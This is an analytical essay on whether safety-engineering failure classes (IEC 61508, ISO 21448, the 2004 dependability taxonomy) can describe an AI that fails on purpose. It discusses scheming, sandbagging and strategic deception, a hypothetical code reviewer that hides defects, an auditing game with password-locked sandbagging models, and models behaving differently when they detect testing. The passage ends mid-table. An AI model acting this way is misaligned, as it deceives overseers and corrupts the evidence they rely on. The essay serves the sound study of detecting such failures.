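# Can engineering hazard taxonomies represent a system that fails on purpose?

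## What hazard taxonomies are for, and what it means to fail on purpose

A hazard taxonomy sorts the causes of dangerous behaviour in engineered systems. The international standards for cars, railways and chemical plants contain taxonomies that together cover parts that wear out, mistakes in a design, and limits on what a fully working system can do. Research on AI has added another possible cause, which is that a system could have done its task correctly but did it badly because that served some goal. It is an open question whether the older classes can include this cause. The answer matters because engineers choose tests and protections by class.

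### Why engineers sort causes

Ron Bell, an engineer at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gave the basic reason for classifying causes of failure in the International Labour Organization's safety encyclopaedia in 1998. A designer has to recognise the possible causes to take adequate precautions against each, and the precautions differ.

Duplication is the standard illustration. Suppose an engineer fits two controllers so that one can take over if the other fails. If each fails at random on one demand in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together on only one demand in ten thousand. But suppose both run the same software, and it contains a mistake. Because they receive the same input, they go wrong at the same moment, and the second controller gives no protection. The engineer therefore needs to know which kind of cause to guard against before adding a second controller.

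The available evidence also differs by class. Manufacturers can measure how often worn parts fail. Bell thought it difficult and often impossible to quantify the probability of failure for complex systems that include software, so assurance of software came to rely on the procedures for writing and checking it. Bell also cites an analysis of 34 control-system incidents. In 60 per cent of them, the failure was built in before the system entered use, and data on ageing components would not have revealed it.

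Newer taxonomies follow the same logic. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, radar and laser scanners by origin, partly to match each class with a suitable safety analysis. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind group the risks of advanced AI by which mitigations would work against them. They add that their groups overlap and omit some risks, which matters little if the purpose is to choose a response.

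### From a fault to harm

To introduce the basic vocabulary, suppose that a pump fills a tank at a waterworks, and a program stops the pump when a sensor reports that the tank is 90 per cent full. The programmer forgot that the sensor's cable could come loose. If it does, the program keeps using the last reading it received.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, finds this vague, since almost anything is a potential source of something. Ladkin suggests reading it as a state in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and one or two are missing. A running pump with a loose sensor cable is a hazard in this sense. A *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, here the tank overflowing into a room where people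 work among electrical equipment.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Ladkin points out that the standard's definition leaves the combining obscure. A regular cyclist is certain to get a scratch sooner or later and has a small chance of dying under a car; which severity goes with which probability? The older definition, which the glossary *Definitions and Terminology* traces to Abraham de Moivre in 1711, avoids the trouble by taking the expected value of harm. Each possible harm has a probability p and a severity s, and the risk is the sum of the products:

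R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

If an overflow has a one-in-fifty chance of happening in a given year and would cost £100,000, it contributes £2,000 a year to the expected loss. The severity is fairly easy to estimate, but for anything other than wear, it is often unclear where the probability should come from.

Engineers also distinguish faults, errors and failures. A *fault* is the cause of an *error*, a wrong internal state, which may lead to a *failure*, a departure from correct service. In the waterworks, the fault is the missing check for a dead sensor, the error is a stored level of 60 per cent when the tank is nearly full, and the failure is that the pump keeps running. The fault can remain in the code for years without causing an error or a failure. According to the glossary, any failure has many causes, and engineers single out as faults the ones they regard as anomalous or contrary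 to a specification. A cause therefore counts as a fault only if someone has specified what the system should do.

### The three main classes

When a light bulb burns out, that is a *random hardware failure*, one caused by physical degradation that happens at an unpredictable time but at a rate people can estimate. According to the *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, the drilling industry's glossary, nobody can predict a single occurrence with certainty, but the failure rate may be predictable, which permits calculation. Spare parts, duplicate channels and regular inspection all work well against these failures.

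A calendar program that skips 29 February has a *systematic failure*. The failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design or the process removes it. Bell writes that the system will fail again whenever the same circumstances recur. Duplicates therefore offer little protection, but an investigator can recreate the circumstances to observe the failure and confirm that a repair has worked.

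The third class, *performance insufficiency*, came later. It is a limit of technical capability that leads to hazardous behaviour under certain conditions although nothing is broken. For example, a car's camera may be in perfect order, with software that does exactly what its designers wrote, and still miss a pedestrian in fog. The fog is the *triggering condition*. In the introduction to the relevant standard, *Road vehicles* (2022), ISO concedes that such insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults. It puts them in a separate class because they need different measures: better sensors, restrictions on where the function may operate, tests across a wide range of traffic scenes, and monitoring of cars on the road.

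Much of this work ends up in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and many other industries have since adopted it. Developers are supposed to begin the case alongside the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. The case depends on an earlier search for hazards, which a taxonomy helps guide. If the taxonomy has no class for some kind of cause, the people searching may never write down a claim about it, and then nobody will look for the evidence.

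### One report, four causes

Suppose the waterworks has an AI model that reviews control software before release. The model reviews the pump program, which still has the loose-cable flaw, and reports "no defects". At least four histories could have led to that report.

- (a) A memory error in the server corrupts the model's output. The model produced a warning, and the warning was lost on its way to the screen.
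- (b) A software bug drops the file. The model reviews an empty folder and finds nothing wrong with it.
- (c) The model reads the program and cannot spot the flaw.
- (d) The model spots the flaw and withholds it. Say that a reported defect would delay the release, and that the model's processing favours an on-time release over an accurate review.

In each case the output is the same, and the room floods if the cable comes loose, but the remedies have little in common. For (a), the company can rerun the review on another machine, and the warning will almost certainly appear. Rerunning it won't help with (b), but a log that compares the files sent with the files received will reveal the bug, which the company can then fix. For (c), the company can plant known flaws in practice programs and count how many the model misses. If it misses many that involve silent sensors, the company can retrain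 it or give that kind of code to a human reviewer.

All of these can go wrong in (d). A second run may well return the same answer, because the processing and the incentive are the same. The log shows that the file arrived. If no release depends on a practice program, the model may correctly report every planted flaw, and the company will conclude that its model is good at finding such flaws, which is true but doesn't help. Retraining the model to find flaws would improve an ability it already has.

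### Scheming, sandbagging and strategic deception

AI safety researchers have several names for behaviour like that in (d), and define them slightly differently. The broadest is *scheming*, which means pursuing goals the developers did not intend while hiding those goals or the abilities that serve them. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count a system as scheming only if it is misaligned (its objectives differ from those its developers intended), covert, and strategic (it carries out plans of several steps instead of merely reacting). Many of them were at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour. Earlier writers used the word for a strategy that a system follows during training. Balesni and colleagues extend it to the system's whole life because they consider the countermeasures largely the same whenever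 the behaviour arises.

Balesni and colleagues also hold that the particular goal does not matter, provided that the system would have reason to conceal it. The guidelines for human annotators in *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, are narrower and require a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power for scheming. The code reviewer in (d), whose only goal is to get a release out on time, could therefore count as scheming under the first definition but not the second. The wider definition is better for the waterworks, because the tank overflows whatever the concealed goal is.

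*Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines *strategic deception* as a system misleading a person or another system with untrue information to achieve a misaligned goal. It treats both sandbagging and strategic deception as forms of scheming. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts all of these in a single category, with sandbagging and the disabling of oversight as examples. The terms are still worth distinguishing. The false "no defects" in (d) is a strategic deception during ordinary work. The same model would be sandbagging if it deliberately missed planted flaws in a qualifying test to stay off a project.

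It is hard to establish how often this happens outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on the social network X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Their count includes "scheming-related" conduct, in which a system acted against its user's intentions without concealment or concealed something without a clear goal of its own, so the number of full cases of scheming must be lower. They list the difficulty of telling scheming from malfunction as one of their method's main limitations because, like the code reviewer, they mostly had the output and had to infer the cause.

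### A working definition

None of these terms is quite general enough to compare with an engineering taxonomy, since scheming requires concealment and sandbagging requires a test. In the broader sense used here, a system *fails on purpose* when it departs from intended behaviour because its own processing selects the departure as a means to an outcome.

The definition does not depend on any view about consciousness. For example, a chess program can lose its queen because its search stopped too early and overlooked the capture, or because its search found that giving up the queen leads to checkmate four moves later. The two captures can look identical on the board, but the computation behind them differs. We can test for this difference by changing the position so that the checkmate is no longer possible. A program that was sacrificing its queen would then keep it, while one that had overlooked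 the capture would still lose it.

Engineers already reason about causes in this way. *Definitions and Terminology* calls one thing a necessary causal factor of another if both occurred and the second would not have occurred without the first. In variant (d), the effect that a defect report would have on the release date is such a factor, because without that effect the model would report the flaw. In (c), the model misses the flaw regardless of the release schedule.

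Such a check is hard to run on a real model because a change in behaviour can have more mundane explanations. Researchers sometimes build "password-locked" models, which they train to do badly unless a certain string of text is present. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) required models of this kind to score at least ten percentage points higher on some task when given the password. The gap proves that the model has an ability it does not always show, but not that it underperforms in order to achieve a goal, so the paper treats conditional underperformance as an imperfect proxy for strategic underperformance. A convincing check on the code reviewer would have to vary the consequences of a defect report and hold everything else constant. But a model has only its input and its training to go on, so a change in the consequences reaches it as a change in the text, and the investigator has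 to work out whether it responded to the consequences or to the text.

The investigator also can't rely on the model's written reasoning to show whether it failed on purpose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents for which that reasoning is the main evidence, since it does not always reflect the process that produced the output. A sentence about hiding something from the user may have had no effect on what the model did, and a model may also underperform strategically without writing any such sentence.

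Two neighbouring cases fall outside the definition, and the first is the mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance. Variant (c) is of this type. The processing did not select the harm as a means to anything. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, including testing, to reduce such risks drastically because there is no adversary.

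The other case is obedience to a malicious user. Suppose that a dishonest contractor tells the model to pass the pump program whatever it finds, and the model complies. The report again reads "no defects", and the model may well have spotted the flaw. This time a person chose the outcome, so the obvious countermeasures are to limit who may give the model instructions and to decide which instructions it should refuse. A 2004 engineering taxonomy classifies faults that humans introduce to cause harm as malicious faults. Shaffer Shane and colleagues draw both boundaries in their scoring rules. They count a false statement only if there are signs that it served a goal the system was pursuing, and they count behaviour that a user engineered only if the system went beyond what the user had asked for.

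Some failures fall between purpose and habit. Shah and colleagues say that a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly", but they stretch the word to cover a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct. For example, human raters might have marked the code reviewer down during training whenever it reported awkward defects. Training selected the habit of passing over them, and the model now does so without computing any consequences. Under the working definition, it is not failing on purpose, but its behaviour may look the same from outside, and a company that has ruled out purpose would still have to worry about it.

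### Four questions for any taxonomy

A taxonomy may have a category for variant (d) and still be useless to the waterworks. Judging whether it is useful requires asking four questions.

1. **Does the scheme count the behaviour as a failure?** This depends on the specification. If the waterworks specified only that the model must return a verdict on every file, then "no defects" satisfies it, and (d) is correct service. If the specification calls for every defect the model detects, (d) violates it.

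2. **Can it locate the origin?** In (a) the origin is a memory chip and in (b) a line of code, and an engineer can point to either. In (d) the program under review is flawed, but that flaw does not explain the false report. The explanation lies somewhere in what the model learned and in the situation that made withholding useful, and a scheme that offers only "software" as an answer has not narrowed the search by much.

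3. **Does it select a countermeasure that works?** By ISO's own reasoning this is the strongest ground for having a separate class. A scheme that puts (d) together with (c) will send the company off to improve the model's skill at finding flaws.

4. **Does it specify what evidence counts?** Failure rates will do for (a), and for (b) a reproduced bug and a tested repair. A good score on planted flaws is sound evidence against (c). It bears on (d) only if the model treats a practice program in the same way as a real one, and the score alone cannot establish that.

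## A model that underperforms deliberately, classified by the functional safety standards

Checking whether an engineering class can describe a system that deliberately underperforms is easier with a model whose real ability is known. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, built several such models with colleagues from the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. The models are password-locked, so supplying the password reveals each one's full ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a second team's attempt to identify them in 2025.

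### The auditing game

A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how any of the models had been trained. To win, the blue team had to rate the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each sandbagger and 50 per cent or less for each benign model, and present evidence that a referee could follow.

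One sandbagger, Cedar, started out as Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The red team trained it to answer like a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, whenever the password was missing. One test question lists a clarinet, a couch, four chairs, five trombones and several other things, and asks how many musical instruments there are. Cedar correctly answers 11 when it has the password, but without it, Cedar miscounts the way the small model does and answers 8. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking puzzles.

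The benign models had features that could attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple slipped into Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was the small Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with poor results.

In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours, could not retrain the models, and classified one of the five correctly. It reported more than 90 per cent confidence that each of the three benign models was sandbagging, and it declared Cedar the only model fit for deployment. The rules rewarded extreme figures, so the team was probably less sure than this suggests. In the second round, it had 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. Its confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent, but its confidence for Oak fell from 93 to 49 per cent. It finished with two of the five right, slightly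 below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

### What exposed the sandbagging and what did not

Reading the models' answers mostly misled the blue team. An AI agent that the team used to compare transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on a science test as suspicious, and suggested that the model had aimed for a result that looked neither weak nor strong. The team also distrusted Yew because it repeated commands that had already failed, although the ordinary small Llama does this too. The team found nothing odd in Cedar's transcripts.

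The team then tried a range of prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that a sandbagger's score would jump. The benign models' scores also jumped, in some cases by more than Cedar's.

*Probes*, which are simple classifiers that work on a model's internal activity instead of its output, did better. The blue team trained probes to tell honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests. But double negatives also produced high readings, and the team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. This weakness also appears outside the game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes behave differently from model to model and carry over poorly from one type of deception to another.

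Retraining worked best. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one correct solution from a stronger model, which raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Benign models sometimes improved too, and Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. The paper concludes that it may be easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it.

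The exercise involved only ten models, counting a trial game, and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate. The red team also trained the underperformance in directly. As far as anyone can tell, Cedar has no goal that a low score would serve, so it resembles a system that fails on purpose but is not quite one. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal it, or harder, if it adapted to attempts to draw out its ability.

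### Experiments from 2026

A model's confession to sandbagging is weak evidence if ordinary models readily confess too. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to the auditing game's models and to ordinary ones. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three of eleven questions, agreeing, for instance, that it had been trained to imitate a weaker model. The 8B version falsely confessed on six.

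Another way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from clinics that test for feigned memory loss. Somebody who knows nothing will get about 50 of 100 two-choice questions right by guessing. A patient who gets only 20 right must be recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform, but they did not avoid the right answers in this way. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, tended to choose answers by their position in the list. This habit is detectable, but a more capable model could in principle imitate the spread of honest answers.

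*Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to strategic underperformance. The study fine-tuned Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, and gave it a reason to do badly. The model was told that it had answered ten questions correctly so far, and that any model that got more than ten right would have some of its capabilities removed. A wrong answer counted as sandbagging only if a second AI model read the reasoning and judged the error deliberate. The model was also told in the prompt to underperform covertly, so the test doesn't separate purpose from obedience. The paper notes that sandbagging is a shortfall from a model's true ability, which is often unknown, a difficulty that a password avoids.

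It is less clear whether models do this unprompted. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes sandbag on request, but had no evidence that any had attempted it spontaneously. *Option-Order Randomisation* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as a case of spontaneous strategic underperformance, though that study used contrived scenarios. It also credits van der Weij and colleagues with finding earlier that leading models can do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their general performance.

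### Whether anything has failed

*Functional safety* standards deal with hazards that arise when electronic systems malfunction. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain in a car when the electronics work as designed. An engineer has to decide whether a sandbagging model, which underperforms deliberately, has failed before choosing among the standards' classes.

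Suppose a developer tests a model for skill at cyberattacks. The model deliberately underperforms, so the developer concludes that light safeguards are enough and releases it. A criminal later uses the model to break into a hospital's network. The model works at full strength during the attack. The failure happened earlier, in a test, and engineers normally regard a test as a source of evidence about a product's function, not as part of that function.

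Definitions of failure differ on whether deliberate underperformance counts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adopts a software engineering definition, in which a failure is the end of the ability to perform a required function, or an inability to perform it within specified limits. Cedar has the ability, so on a literal reading it has not failed. ISO 26262, as Possenti and colleagues report it, defines a failure as the termination of an intended behaviour because of a fault. This definition fits Cedar better, provided the developer intended the model to do its best on tests. The remedy is therefore to state that intention as a requirement that the model show its full ability in every evaluation. A low score from a capable model would then violate the specification.

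### Random hardware failure

Random hardware failure is the easiest class to rule out, because it requires physical degradation. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, finds the IEC 61508 definition incomplete, since a few stray photons can flip a bit in memory. Even a definition that covered such disturbances would not include Cedar, whose underperformance involves neither wear nor a physical disturbance.

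The class is useful because its failure rates are predictable, as a note to the same definition confirms. Someone could measure how often Cedar gets the instrument question wrong, but adding the password changes that rate at once, on the same computer, so a rate measured in one condition need not hold in the other.

Khlaaf argues that methods for analysing random failures do not suit AI, even though language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. These methods include failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a machine's parts, the ways each can break and the consequences, and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could produce it. Khlaaf objects that such techniques were developed for components with known functions and measured failure rates, such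 as a mean time between failures. Software has no comparable rates. Its failures stem from design, and an analyst who concentrates on parts will miss behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. If models behave unpredictably, Khlaaf thinks that makes the methods less applicable.

Cedar illustrates this. Its processors and memory chips can all pass inspection, and a parts list would not include imitating a weaker model as a fault. Khlaaf's argument shows that AI failures do not belong in the random class, and Khlaaf treats them as systematic. But the argument applies equally to a program with a leap-year bug, so it does not settle whether deliberate underperformance needs its own class.

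### Systematic failure

IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one that is related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by modifying the design, the manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or "other relevant factors". Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014) reproduces this definition.

Cedar satisfies both conditions. The underperformance returns whenever the password is missing. Retraining removes it, which changes either the design or the manufacturing process, depending on how one describes the making of a model. Supplying the password also removes it, and that would be a change of operating procedure. A model that underperformed for strategic reasons would also fit, with its learned goal and the prospect of some consequence as the cause. But the fit matters less than whether the usual remedies work, because "other relevant factors"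 leaves room for almost anything except wear.

The first remedy is a rigorous development process. The introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) allows engineers to claim that a safety function has reached its target if they have met all the standard's requirements, even though they generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures. For a function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the most ambitious target is one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands. The requirements behind this claim rest on judgement and practical experience in industry.

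There is much less experience of that kind to draw on for a trained model. Developers write the training program and select the data, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly, so the model could sandbag even if their records were complete and their training code correct. Rigour does help with some causes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge could accidentally teach it to underperform, as could training that discourages open refusals but not hidden ones. A reviewer could spot either problem in a training plan.

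Reviewing the finished product is harder. A programmer can read a conventional program and find the missing check for a loose cable. The nearest equivalents for a model are reading its transcripts and probing its internal activity. In the auditing game, the transcripts showed no sign that Cedar was sandbagging. The probes did, but they also reacted to Baobab's harmless double negatives.

Testing can verify that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. A high score on hacking puzzles is good evidence that the model can solve them, provided the answers have not leaked. When the ability is dangerous, a low score would reassure the developer, but it may reflect sandbagging rather than inability.

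A repair is also hard to verify. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on an example from a general reasoning test. Its score on that test rose by 7 points, but its score on the hacking puzzles did not improve. A developer who checked the repair only on the reasoning test would have thought the training had worked.

ISO 26262 rates a hazard by severity, by how easily people can control it, and by exposure, the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting grades. A malfunction that could kill and is hard to control gets grade D, the strictest, when the dangerous situation is common, but only grade A, the most lenient, when the situation is very rare. The more lenient grade makes sense if the malfunction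 and the situation coincide by chance. But a system that fails on purpose could wait for the situation to arise, so the situation's rarity would offer little protection.

### The case for leaving it there

There is nevertheless a good argument that "systematic" is enough. Engineers define the class by what removes the failure, and they have never needed to know what a program was "trying" to do. In the auditing game, a single correct demonstration restored both Cedar and Oak without any diagnosis, and it also improved some benign models that had merely been underperforming. A developer who wants an accurate score does not need to know why the earlier one was low. The paper therefore recommends that developers routinely train models on the test task as a precaution, at least for now. A separate class would also be harder to apply, because engineers would have to establish purpose before they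 could classify a failure, and the blue team could not reliably recognise even conditional underperformance in 240 hours.

The strength of this argument depends on whether retraining would work on a model with a reason to resist it. The paper gives three reasons for caution. Password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. For open-ended tasks such as research, developers may have no correct demonstrations to train on. A model might also perform well wherever it detected training and continue to underperform elsewhere, so that the retraining appeared to succeed. A calendar program that skips 29 February, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not someone is checking the repair.

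On balance, the systematic class is a reasonable fit for a sandbagging model, because it directs engineers to the design and to retraining rather than to spare parts. But its rules of evidence assume that a product behaves the same way when checked as in ordinary use. ISO separated performance insufficiencies from systematic faults because they called for different measures, and a product whose behaviour depends on whether someone is checking it has a claim to separate treatment for the same reason.

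### Performance insufficiency

ISO 21448 seems more promising at first because nothing in Cedar is broken. The standard includes unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms among the causes it covers, and a table in its introduction assigns the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to it (ISO, 2022). But its definition of a performance insufficiency requires a limitation of technical capability and a triggering condition that activates it.

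The triggering condition is easy to find. In ISO's example, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes hard, and the trigger is whatever circumstance leads to the mistake. For Oak, the trigger is a hacking puzzle. For the model in *Propensities Please*, it is the information that one more correct answer will have unwelcome consequences. For other models, the trigger could be any sign that they are being tested.

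Cedar lacks such a limitation, however. ISO's examples are limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation. Cedar can count musical instruments, but the small Llama it imitates cannot do so reliably and therefore has a genuine performance insufficiency. The two models can make the same sort of mistake, though only the Llama belongs in the class. An engineer who puts Cedar there anyway would naturally try to improve its counting, which needs no improvement.

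ISO 21448 also has a category for *insufficiencies of specification*, such as a cruise control whose specification doesn't adequately define the distance to keep from the car in front. A developer could argue that sandbagging belongs here, because nobody told the model to do its best on tests. Engineers can add the missing distance to the cruise control's specification and program the car to keep it. But adding a sentence to a model's specification does not by itself change what the model has learned. The developer still has to train the model to comply and then find out whether it does, which is again the problem of verification.

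The standard's main method is to search for dangerous scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how engineers divide driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then look for the unknown hazardous ones and modify the system to deal with them. Suppose testers drive a car through fog at night and it fails to detect a pedestrian. The result is also informative about public roads, because fog affects the camera the same way there.

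If a model reacts to signs of testing, a fake hacking task in a laboratory and a real one in a customer's office are different scenarios, even if the technical problem is identical. Testers could then run thousands of laboratory tasks without learning how the model behaves in the office.

Two of ISO's measures, restricting where a function may operate and monitoring it in use, work better against deliberate underperformance. A model with no access to a hospital's network cannot break into that network, whatever its test score. But developers may use the test score to decide how many restrictions a model needs, in which case a model that successfully underperformed on purpose would get fewer.

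### The clauses on malice

Both IEC 61508 and ISO 21448 mention deliberate harm. Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1 requires engineers to determine the hazards of the equipment and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find such action to be a foreseeable security threat, they should carry out a security threats analysis. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* sets out this clause and the others on security, and points out how little they require. Engineers have to analyse threats and document any protective measures they take, but the standard does not require any particular measure.

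The context suggests that the clause does not treat the equipment itself as the malevolent party, although it names no actor and "unauthorised action" would fairly describe an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. Malevolent action is listed with fault conditions and foreseeable misuse as one of the circumstances under which the equipment may have to operate. A note refers to IEC 62443, a series of standards on the cybersecurity of industrial systems. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* considers malicious people and malware, and reports that security experts regard insiders as one of the greatest threats. An insider is a fairly good analogy for a sandbagging model, since both have legitimate access. But the insider is still a person who interferes with the control system, and even malware enters the plant from elsewhere.

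ISO 21448 is more explicit. Its scope excludes cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Its table of causes lists attacks under external factors and refers them to ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is within the scope, but misuse means unintended human behaviour. The table also lists causes within the system, but deliberate action is not among them.

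Khlaaf's distinction between safety and security helps explain the gap. Safety work aims to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from hostile agents or conditions. A sandbagging model threatens its surroundings, as in a safety problem, but defending against it requires thinking about an opponent, as in a security problem.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company follows IEC 61508 and lists "model deliberately underperforms in evaluation" as a possible hazard. Because the action is deliberate, the engineer refers it to the security team. That team looks for intruders, stolen passwords and tampered files, finds none, and reports that the system is secure. The engineer and the security team have both done what the standard asks, but neither has examined why the model might deliberately underperform.

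### Revisions in progress

Standards bodies are now adding AI to these documents. For cars, the new text is ISO/PAS 8800. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe it as a complement to the existing standards, for use whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model and especially when the risk stems from the model's behaviour or performance. "Behaviour" could include sandbagging, but their worked example is a mistake, in which a perception system wrongly judges a road suitable for hands-off driving. They trace the hazard to a problem in what the system learned.

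Voting on part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association expects the new edition early in 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the scope of IEC's new part 1 (2026), the series sets no requirements for "malevolent action arising from a security risk" except in the hazard and risk analysis. This keeps the arrangement in the 2010 edition and ties malevolence more closely to security.

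The new edition deals with AI through "software technology classes". In the draft of part 1 that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, the standard applies to class I as it stands, and to class II only with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft mentions only the hardware that runs the software, although a draft of part 3, on software, lists all three classes. The classes sort AI by how far the existing requirements can cover it, and they do not add a new kind of cause of failure to the existing two, random and systematic.

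ISO/IEC TS 22440 is unfinished. The German standards body DIN still lists part 1 as a project in its *Artificial intelligence* catalogue entry, and the comment period for a committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* entry. Under the proposal on BSI's site, the specification would include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which again places the threat outside the system.

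The planned scope does include two matters that bear on deliberate failure. One is the use of AI to develop and verify safety functions, which is what the code reviewer at the waterworks does. The other is the use of conventional safety functions to guard a system containing AI. A float switch that cuts the pump's power at 95 per cent would prevent the overflow whether the reviewer had missed the flaw or concealed it. However, this kind of protection works only when a simple sensor can detect the danger, and such a sensor cannot detect whether a model has deliberately underperformed on a test.

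## The 2004 dependability taxonomy and its class of malicious faults

The functional safety standards leave deliberate harm to the security team. In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues put accidents and sabotage into a single classification in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Their paper continued work that a joint committee of computer engineers had started in 1980 and that a 1992 book had already extended to malicious faults. They write that dependability engineers had by then realised that nonmalicious faults were only part of their problem. Their classification seems more likely to have a place for a model that fails on purpose than IEC 61508, whose clause on malevolent action concerns threats from outside the equipment.

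### Eight viewpoints

The taxonomy describes a fault from eight viewpoints, each with two options. Five apply to any fault: whether it arose during development or use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, whether nature or people caused it, whether it affects hardware or software, and whether it is permanent or transient. The other three (objective, intent and capability) apply only to faults that people cause.

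Eight viewpoints with two options each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Many make no sense. For example, a cosmic ray has neither an objective nor a level of competence. Avižienis and colleagues judged 31 combinations likely and acknowledged that others might be found.

The missing check for a loose cable at the waterworks illustrates the human-made branch. If the programmer forgot the check, the fault is nonmalicious and nondeliberate, a mistake. If the programmer thought of the check but left it out to save money, the fault is still nonmalicious but deliberate, a bad decision. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after the system has misbehaved.

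Either kind can result from accident or incompetence. For example, a good programmer may introduce a fault by accident on a bad day, while someone who never learned how sensors fail may introduce one because they weren't qualified for the job. Avižienis and colleagues added this distinction in 2004 and expect that a board of inquiry or a court may have to draw it.

If the programmer left the check out in order to flood the building, the fault is malicious, and the taxonomy doesn't classify it further by intent or capability. Malicious faults are either intrusion attempts, which come from outside the system, or *malicious logic*, which is harmful code in the system itself. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of slides on the taxonomy by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, lists six kinds of malicious logic, including the Trojan horse (a useful program with a hidden harmful function), the logic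 bomb (which does damage when some condition occurs) and the trapdoor or backdoor (a concealed way past a system's protections). In AI research, "backdoor" also means hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

### Two identical models

Suppose two companies each train a model to review code. They start from the same open model and use the same settings and data, so they end up with the same *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The data includes several hundred old reviews in which somebody passed a flawed program because a deadline was close. From these, both models learn to work out whether a defect report would delay a release, and to withhold the report if it would.

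At the first company, a bribed employee slipped the old reviews into the training data. At the second, the reviews were in an archive that nobody had read closely.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) produced a simpler case of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The researchers chose the poisonous recipes, but they point out that such examples can get into real training data by accident or through deliberate data poisoning. The same recipes would have the same effect on the model in either case.

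The taxonomy classifies the two code reviewers as follows.

| Viewpoint | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development | Development |
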